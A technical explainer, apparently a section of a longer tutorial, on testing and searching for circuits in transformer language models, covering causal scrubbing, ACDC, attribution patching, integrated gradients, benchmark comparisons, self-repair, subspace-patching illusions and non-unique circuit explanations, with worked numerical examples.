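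Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They hypothesised that two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis scored 88% with added detail about how the pair of heads gets its information, 84% with added detail about the third head instead, and 72% with both. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, and the last one could combine activations from 51 inputs in one run.

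The 72% also shows how the choice of denominator can make a score misleading. The original model is almost never wrong, and its loss of 0.0003 is the 100% mark. The 0% mark is its loss when the labels are shuffled. On this scale, 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the sequences are balanced, and a model that gave every sequence a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of only 0.57.

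In Redwood Research's tests on induction, a hypothesis like the minimal account recovered 35% of the performance, and additions like those Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later made raised this to 86%. These figures can't be compared with their 28.2% and 73.5%, because Redwood Research used only text where induction is likely to help and averaged the loss before comparing. In both studies, though, the minimal account misses most of the effect. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the detailed write-up, acknowledges that even the final hypotheses are neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a person.

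### Wrong hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can accept false hypotheses for reasons besides limited data. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tests the method on small hand-built programs whose workings are known. The method did well on a program that adds four digits in a certain order. Of the 24 possible orders, those equivalent to the true one had a loss of about 0, and worse guesses had higher losses.

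But take a program that should add up a list of numbers and always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1. A false hypothesis says that this number doesn't matter, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Last number | Share of cases | Original error | Error after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
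| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The average error is 2 both before and after the replacement, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. The absolute change in error averages 1 across inputs, so checking inputs individually would have caught the mistake. This kind of cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, because a replacement then has more room to improve the answer by accident.

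Other failures occur however one averages. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two programs that sort a list by different algorithms unless the hypothesis describes the intermediate steps, because their inputs and outputs are the same. It also can't separate two properties that always occur together. In Wang and colleagues' main prompts, the repeated name is always the subject of the second clause, so the hypothesis that a head detects repetition would permit the same replacements as the hypothesis that it detects the subject.

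A hypothesis can score better by leaving out part of the mechanism. Redwood Research give the negative name movers as an example of heads that restrain a useful rule. On prompts where the rule always works, these heads only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that ignores them overstates how much the rule contributes. The researchers suggest letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis and measuring how much its score changes.

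In practice, a replacement needs another input with exactly the same value of the property, which may not exist if the property is a continuous quantity or a rare combination of names. Miller and colleagues also left out tests on complete paths because there are too many of them.

Variengien, one of Wang's co-authors, later applied causal scrubbing to the name circuit, keeping all the MLPs because the original paper made no claims about them. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, called the results on that task mediocre. In comments on the original post, he wrote that causal scrubbing had mainly produced negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up such work a few months later. He now thinks researchers should judge their methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models.

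### Comparing a circuit with chance

A percentage is hard to judge without knowing how other circuits would score. One can draw, say, 200 random circuits with the same number of heads and score them the same way. If three do at least as well as the proposed circuit, the chance of a random one doing so is about 2%. This is only weak evidence for the proposed circuit, because a circuit that lacks half the relevant heads could also beat a random one.

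*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns several such requirements into formal statistical tests. The tests measure how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Of six published circuits, one that completes Python documentation in a four-layer model passed the test for unnecessary parts. The paper also reports that, for two of the six, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

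The Python circuit also shows that passing one test is weak evidence of passing another. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, the circuit scored much better if they substituted mean values than if they substituted values from another prompt. It scored poorly when they kept its heads only at the positions its discoverers had listed, which suggests that the heads also matter at other positions.

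### What to report with a score

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only alongside:

- the heads, connections and token positions in the circuit, and anything the test left intact for free, such as MLPs or early layers
- whether the test ablated components, connections or complete paths, and whether it started from the reference run or the counterfactual one
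- the replacement values, including which prompts they came from and how many went into each mean
- the prompts tested, with separate scores for different templates
- the measure of the output, what counts as 0% and 100%, and whether averaging came before or after taking differences and ratios
- the spread across prompts, and the score of random circuits of the same size.

In outline, Wang and colleagues' main test of the name circuit left the MLPs intact, kept 26 heads at their listed positions, and replaced all other head outputs with their means over three-name prompts from the same template. The average logit difference was 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, and the ratio of these averages is 87%.

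## Searching many connections at once

Someone who traces a circuit by hand patches only the connections that look promising. A search of every connection in GPT-2 small has to cover 32,491. Of these, 28,512 are between attention heads, because each of the 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head has three possible connections, through the later head's query, key or value. The rest involve the embedding, the MLPs or the logits.

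Exact path patching of the head-to-head connections takes two runs per connection, or about 57,000 runs for one pair of prompts and 11.4 million for 200 pairs. Saving the altered inputs of all the later heads in one run per sender can nearly halve this number, but each connection still needs its own final run.

Smaller units, such as neurons, are harder to search because there are more of them. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

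### Adding the strongest heads first

The simplest shortcut is to rank whole heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this on the number-completion prompts by patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with its output for a different number and measuring the KL divergence. They then kept the highest-ranked heads and corrupted all paths through the others. Keeping only heads 9.1 and 8.8 recovered 72.8% of the loss, and keeping eight heads recovered 98.0%.

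This is quick, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend it only as a starting point. It produces a ranked list of heads but doesn't show which ones feed into which. Redundant heads can also rank near the bottom, because the method tests heads one at a time.

### Pruning one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backwards search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, works as follows:

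1. Start with every connection in place, and order the components from the logits back to the embedding.
2. Take a connection into the first component and replace its signal with the one from the counterfactual prompt. Leave all earlier removals in place.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the pruned model's. If the replacement raised it by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
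4. Do the same for the component's other incoming connections, then move to the next component.

The two-layer network from before, with output $f_1(a) + a$, shows how this goes. The reference input is 1, the counterfactual input is 0 and the full output is 12. With the distance from 12 in place of the KL divergence and a threshold of 3, ACDC makes these decisions:

| Connection tested | Output without it | Distance from 12 | Rise in distance | Decision |
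|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 \to$ output | 3 | 9 | 9 | keep |
| $f_0 \to$ output | 10 | 2 | 2 | remove |
| $x \to$ output | 9 | 3 | 1 | remove |
| $f_0 \to f_1$ | 1 | 11 | 8 | keep |
| $x \to f_1$ | 4 | 8 | 5 | keep |
| $x \to f_0$ | 1 | 11 | 8 | keep |

ACDC applies the threshold to each removal separately, so small errors can add up. The final circuit is off by 3, although neither removal added more than 2. The order of testing can matter too. When either of two components is enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case.

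On the task of completing a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the name task, one run recovered only heads from the published circuit. To compare ACDC with other methods, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the published circuit above a random one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing. They compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which learns how much of each component's normal signal to keep while favouring small circuits, and with a ranking of components by gradients:

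| Method | Names, KL divergence | Names, logit difference | Years, KL divergence | Years, probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Gradient ranking | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.693 | 0.706 |

ACDC scored best of the three methods on both tasks when it used KL divergence, and worst on both when it used the task's own measure. It also missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, because removing a head that hurts the answer looks like an improvement. It found them with KL divergence only at very low thresholds. Conmy and colleagues caution that the published circuits probably contain unnecessary connections and lack some important ones, so even a perfect AUC would only show that a method agrees with earlier researchers.

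The exact pruning rule also matters. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes ACDC as removing a connection when doing so barely changes the measure in either direction. Conmy and colleagues tried a rule of that kind on the name task and found it much less effective than the one above.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

ACDC still needs about one run per connection. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, avoids this by estimating the effects from gradients. Let $M(a)$ be the measure of the output as a function of one activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that patching would make to that activation. For a small change,

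$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ is the rate at which the output changes with each entry of $a$. One backward pass, as in training, computes it for every activation in the model. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give all the values of $\delta$. Three passes are therefore enough to score every component on a pair of prompts.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) extends the method to connections and calls it edge attribution patching. The score of a connection is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input:

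$$\big(o_{\text{sender}}(x_c) - o_{\text{sender}}(x_r)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_{\text{receiver}}}.$$

After the same three passes, each of the 32,491 scores takes only a dot product.

The estimate is exact if everything after the patch is linear. In the small network, patching the connection from $f_0$ to $f_1$ moves the input of $f_1(a) = a^2$ from 3 to 1. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is $6 \times (-2) = -12$. The true change is $1 - 9 = -8$. The estimate overstates the drop because it uses the gradient at 3, and the curve flattens as the input falls to 1.

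### When the gradient misses a component

An overestimate does little harm if one then patches the top-ranked components exactly. A large underestimate is a bigger problem, because nobody will check that component. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such underestimates.

The first is a saturated softmax, which also made gradients inaccurate for the hand-built induction head. With a match score of 10, removing the match lowers the attention weight from 0.9998 to 0.2, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.002.

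Kramár and colleagues correct this by calculating the new attention weights exactly, then multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. This leaves only the steps after the softmax approximated. In the hand-built head, every step after the softmax is linear, so the corrected estimate is exact. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

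The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 4 indirectly through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total effect is 5 − 5 = 0, and the head drops out of the ranking.

The GradDrop correction makes one estimate per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then sums the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the example, blocking the later layer gives 5 and blocking any other gives 0, so the score is 5/11, or about 0.45, and the head stays in the ranking. GradDrop takes an extra backward pass per layer. It helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

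Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and that fixes based on the patched component's own nonlinearity don't account for this. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network along the patch was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

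They instead add the next term of the Taylor series, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^T H \delta$, where the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output measure. For $a^2$, the second derivative is 2, so the term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times (-2)^2 = 4$, which corrects the estimate from −12 to the exact value, −8. If this term is large relative to the first estimate, the estimate may be unreliable. Here the ratio is 4/12. For larger changes, they split the patch into several steps. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

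It's not clear that this correction is worth the extra compute for whole heads. It takes one forward and two backward passes per component, while patching the component exactly takes one forward pass. Once the estimate for a head looks unreliable, patching that head exactly seems both faster and more accurate.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

Another remedy, called integrated gradients, is to average the gradient over the whole distance between the two values. Between 3 and 1, the gradient of $a^2$ falls steadily from 6 to 2. Its average is 4, which gives the correct change of −8. In practice one samples a few points. With five evenly spaced points starting at 3 (3, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.4), the average is 4.4 and the estimate is −8.8.

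*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses this averaging for both components and connections. The averaging has two main versions. One moves the activations directly from their reference values to their counterfactual values, and must do so separately for each layer. The faster version moves the token embeddings and recomputes the later activations from them, so five points take about five times as long as plain attribution patching.

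The cheaper version measures something slightly different. As the small network's input moves from 1 to 0, the input of $f_1$ moves from 3 all the way to 0, and its average gradient is 3. The two connections into $f_1$ therefore get:

| Connection | Estimate | Exact effect of patching it alone |
|---|---|---|
| $f_0 \to f_1$ | 3 × (−2) = −6 | −8 |
| $x \to f_1$ | 3 × (−1) = −3 | −5 |
| Sum | −9 | −13 |

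Patching both connections together changes the output by −9, which equals the sum of the two estimates, even though each estimate is wrong for its connection alone. This can help when choosing a whole circuit, because testing a circuit means corrupting many connections at once.

### Routes from a single run

Ferrando and Voita introduced information-flow routes, which need only the run being explained, whereas all of the methods above also need a counterfactual prompt. The method works backwards from the final prediction. At each step it calculates how much each incoming vector contributed to the sum in the residual stream, and keeps the connections whose contributions are above a threshold. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues built an interactive viewer based on this method in *LM Transparency Tool* (2024). They report that the method is about 100 times as fast as typical patching methods,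 and they tested the viewer on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

The method is useful for a first look because it needs no matching prompts and works on any sentence. But a thick line in the graph only means that one vector made up a large part of another. It doesn't show that the prediction would change without the connection, or which property of the prompt the connection carries. A head that writes the same large vector on every prompt would look important, even if it didn't affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". A small vector that a later head depends on could fall below the threshold.

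*Beyond Patching* also ranks components without counterfactual prompts. It takes gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, averages them over paraphrases of each prompt, and finds directions that the gradients share. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, its rankings did about as well as or better than those from edge attribution patching. The tests still used corrupted activations, so the method avoids counterfactuals only in the search. For attention heads, it considers only the value and output matrices, leaving out the query and key matrices that determine where a head attends.

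### Which search finds the best circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on a common benchmark. Each method ranks the connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking and measures their faithfulness. The score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness over the range of sizes, so 0 is best. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, for which the score is an AUC and higher is better. Some of the results were:

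| Method | Known circuit (AUC) | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
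| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |
| Information-flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average, but plain attribution patching was often as good. Information-flow routes did much worse, and on both Llama tasks shown here they scored worse than a random ranking.

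Exact patching, which the other methods try to approximate, performed best on GPT-2 small but was far behind on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many are removed together, as in the small network. Such interactions can't fully explain the gap, though, because the learned mask is trained on many connections at once and wasn't the best method either.

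The scores also depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with more than 50% of the connections make up half of the range, and those with less than 1% make up only 1% of it. The 68 connections that ACDC kept for the year task are about 0.2% of those in GPT-2 small. A method can therefore score close to 0 without being good at finding circuits small enough to study.

Later work has looked at the steps after the ranking. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* keeps the attribution scores, resamples the prompts to find connections whose scores are consistent, and gives priority to strong positive scores. It also replaces greedy selection with integer linear programming, which optimises the whole selection at once. The resulting circuits were more faithful on several of the benchmark's tasks and models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) questions the scores, pointing out that a search only helps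 if the better of two candidate circuits gets the better score. It tests this on the outputs of ACDC and attribution methods, and on models whose circuits are known in advance.

### How far exact checks reach

According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers often rank connections by attribution, then confirm the top ones by patching or ablation. The second step catches connections that attribution overrates but not those it misses. Kramár and colleagues suggest also patching random subsets of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper limit on any effect still hidden among them.

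The size of the model limits what one can check. If each of Llama-3.1 8B's 1,024 heads has its own query, key and value inputs, there are about 1.5 million connections between heads, 53 times as many as in GPT-2 small. The largest models in these studies were:

| Kind of check | Largest model | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every connection | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Mueller and colleagues |
| Exact patching of every head, then of groups of heads | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues |
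| Corrupting everything outside a circuit found by attribution | Llama-3.1 8B | Mueller and colleagues |
| Exact patching of single components, to test attribution scores | Pythia-12B | Kramár and colleagues |

The results on Llama-3.1 8B show that the chosen connections work well together, but not that the estimate for any one of them is right. The tests on Pythia-12B don't cover connections. Among these studies, the largest model used to compare a search over all connections with exact patching of each one has half a billion parameters.

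## What a patching result leaves undecided

A patching result supports fewer conclusions than it may seem to, even when the patch is exact and the model is small enough to check every connection. A head can matter to a prediction even if no single patch shows that it does, and a patch can change a prediction through a route the model doesn't normally use.

### When patching a head changes nothing

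In the earlier model, the answer is the majority output of five heads. If all five output "Mary", switching one or two of them to "John" does not change the answer. Someone who patches the heads one at a time or in pairs would conclude that none of them is involved, although together they are the whole mechanism.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest a more realistic version, in which heads supply correlated evidence to a function that saturates. If five heads each add 2 to a score and a sigmoid converts the score to a probability, removing one head lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9997. Two heads alone would still give 0.98. Measuring the score itself helps here, because it falls by 2 for each head removed.

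The backup name movers raise a different problem, because they change what they write when the main name movers are missing. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total compensation. These heads suppress the name that the name movers copy, so after the ablation they have less to suppress and reduce the logit difference by less. A good part of the apparent backup therefore comes from weaker suppression rather than from other heads taking over the copying.

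Compensation also occurs between whole layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers during factual recall and found that another layer often made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups to form by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit, but replacing the head's output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

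Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed self-repair on a million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection, and so did heads in other model families. The repair was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than offset the effect of the removal, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects on the prediction, but these showed no clear relation to how the prediction changed when the researchers replaced the head's output.

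### Compensation by layer normalisation

Some of this repair needs no other head or neuron. The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's length. If ablating a head changes the factor to $S'$ and nothing else responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect and the logits are shifted to average zero. Take a logit of 15, a head that directly adds 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect.

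The factor usually falls because a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The factor fell in 91% of cases when they resampled the head's output, 99% when they replaced it with its mean and 100% when they set it to zero. Zero-ablating a helpful head in the last layer could even raise the correct token's logit.

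Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They call the figure directional. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, which could inflate the average by turning negative values into zeros. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

This problem affects the logit difference much less, because the rescaling multiplies both logits by the same number. Rescaling by 1.02 raises a logit difference of 3 by only 0.06.

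MLP neurons contribute as well. Some normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when that output disappears. In Llama-7B, the most important such neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens, so one can't identify the backups once and freeze the same ones for every prompt.

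Rushing and Nanda argue that imperfect self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large fractional error in measuring their effects rarely changes which ones belong in the circuit. The argument is weaker for borderline heads, and it fails where repair is complete, which can happen on a narrow set of prompts. In those cases one can patch only the head's direct path to the logits and freeze everything later, including the normalisation. This measures what the head contributes in the intact model, whereas ordinary ablation measures what the model loses without it, so the two results can differ and both be correct.

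Patching heads in groups also helps if the groups are large enough, and having some idea of why backups exist makes the groups easier to choose. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads respond to the same signal that a task is unfinished, and that the first to respond removes the signal. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the main name movers read, the backups began copying names, which supports this idea. However, they note anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups of this kind.

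### When a patch creates its own route

A large effect doesn't guarantee that the model normally uses the patched signal. The clearest example comes from patching along a single direction instead of replacing a component's whole output. For a unit vector $v$, this changes an activation $h$ to

$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v,$$

where $h'$ is the activation on the other input.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network that turns an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first entry has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

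If the input is 1 and the other input is 5, then $h$ is (1, 0, 1) and $h'$ is (5, 0, 5). Patching along the third entry gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which has no third component, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch takes the change in the first entry and writes half of it into the second, which the network normally leaves at 0.

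Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it makes the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but seems to contribute little to the task, and to the residual stream just after that layer. A fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means that the wrong name came out ahead on average:

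| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Predictions switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

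The MLP's output matrix has 3,072 inputs and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on anything later. The trained direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its component in those dimensions is removed. The direction in the residual stream does not have this dependence. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

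They extend the argument to fact editing, in which researchers change one MLP's weights so that a model states, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, such edits resemble patches along a direction that depends heavily on the disconnected dimensions. With those dimensions removed, the patches' success score fell below 0.001, out of a maximum of 1. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

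### The reply to the subspace illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real representations will normally extend into dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction isn't false just because it depends on them.

To show this, they apply the test to the third entry of the small network, which both sides consider faithful. Only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output, and the component of (0, 0, 1) along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction fails the test.

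The result depends on not rescaling the shorter vector to unit length, as the definition of a patch requires. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make matters worse, but working through their example gives the opposite:

| Direction | Output when patched whole | Connected part, not rescaled | Connected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third entry, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
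| Misleading direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Their broader point still holds, because the test doesn't separate the two directions either way. The small network has only one direction that affects its output, so every direction has the same connected part once rescaled. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the two directions' roles. The MLP in GPT-2 small has up to 768 connected dimensions, so the test is more informative there.

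Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They regard a patch that switches only 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, and they point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when almost nothing changes. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the logit difference halves. But the logit difference averages about 3.5 on this task, so the observed fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6, a substantial change for a component that normally does nothing useful.

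Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment seems stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training may have found only a way to produce one particular answer. The name experiment doesn't have this flaw, because its test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, got similar results for both locations, and concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about the names' positions. The groups mostly disagree about whether to blame the method or the way people use it.

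For attention heads, it is useful to check a patched direction against the weights. At least 704 dimensions of a GPT-2 small head's input have no effect on the values it computes, so a large part of a direction found in that input can be irrelevant to those values. Replacing a component's whole output avoids this problem, as the −8% result for the whole MLP shows, but it can still produce combinations of activations that never occur normally.

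### Paths that cancel

If corrupting all the excluded paths at once leaves the output unchanged, the set as a whole is unimportant on those prompts, but individual paths in it may still matter.

Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference whenever a name repeats, and head B subtracts 3 when the repeat comes within ten tokens. On counterfactual prompts without a repeated name, both write 0. If their effects simply add, patching them changes the logit difference as follows:

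| Heads patched | Short prompts | Longer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −3 |
| B | +3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | −3 |

A researcher who uses only short prompts could leave both heads out of the circuit and get a perfect score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept that their method treats paths that nearly cancel as unimportant, and they warn that the cancellation may depend on the choice of prompts.

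The simplest safeguard is to patch the excluded paths separately as well as together. If there are too many to patch one by one, one can split them randomly into two halves and patch each half. Heads A and B land in different halves about half the time, so a few splits would probably reveal their effects. If all the excluded paths are unimportant, patching either half should have little effect in any split.

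Cancellation could also explain the result of the experiment on the layer 8 MLP. The MLP may contain two directions that both carry the position signal but have opposite effects, so that patching one upsets the balance. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely for two reasons. Strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly. Their argument also predicts a similar direction in every MLP between two heads that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

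### More than one circuit can fit

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this by training multi-layer perceptrons to compute simple logical functions. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and tried two research strategies.

One strategy first looks for a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's output, then interprets its neurons as logic gates. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when an experimenter changes them. Neither gave a unique answer:

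| Question | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Does only one circuit reproduce the output? | No, several do so with zero error |
| Does a given circuit have only one interpretation? | No, several are consistent with its activations |
| Does only one algorithm match the network under interventions? | No, several match perfectly |
| Does a given algorithm match in only one place? | No, several sets of neurons match perfectly |

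One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, each in several places in the network.

A simpler network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Let the first neuron compute $a + b$, let the second compute $a + b - 1$ but never less than 0, and let the output be the first minus twice the second:

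| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one of them 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two interpretations fit every row. If any positive value counts as true, the first neuron computes OR, the second computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". If the first neuron counts as true only when its value is exactly 1, it already computes XOR, and the output copies it.

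An intervention distinguishes the two interpretations. With both inputs at 1, setting the second neuron to 0 changes the output from 0 to 2, while the second interpretation predicts no change. The result of Méloux and colleagues is more troubling because incompatible algorithms also remained consistent with their interventions.

Later studies suggest that the problem extends beyond tiny logic networks to language models, but their results differ on how serious it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found circuits with different components that could stand in for one another, so a description of their function might still be unique. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

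These findings may be compatible, since different prompts could reveal copies of one mechanism while different methods reveal different mechanisms. The model's confidence also seems to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Another response is that an explanation needn't be unique. If the aim is to predict or control the model, any circuit that does so reliably is good enough. Méloux and colleagues discuss this position along with stricter criteria. Two circuits can also both fit because the model contains both, as with the five voting heads, in which case the mechanism is redundant. Redundancy doesn't explain cases where two incompatible algorithms describe the same neurons.

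### Prompts outside the test

Every patching result describes the model on a particular set of prompts. For example, the label "backup name mover" comes from the name task, where these heads copy names mainly after an ablation. On more general text, Rushing and Nanda saw cases where they copied names in the intact model. "Backup" therefore describes their role in one task, and the same head may be a main contributor in another.

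Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the problem to training a model, where a low loss on the training data doesn't guarantee a low loss on other data. Testing a wider range of prompts makes a hypothesis more likely to hold on other inputs, but patching can't prove it without testing every possible input.

Rare failures are easy to miss even within the intended range of prompts. If a hypothesis fails badly on one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

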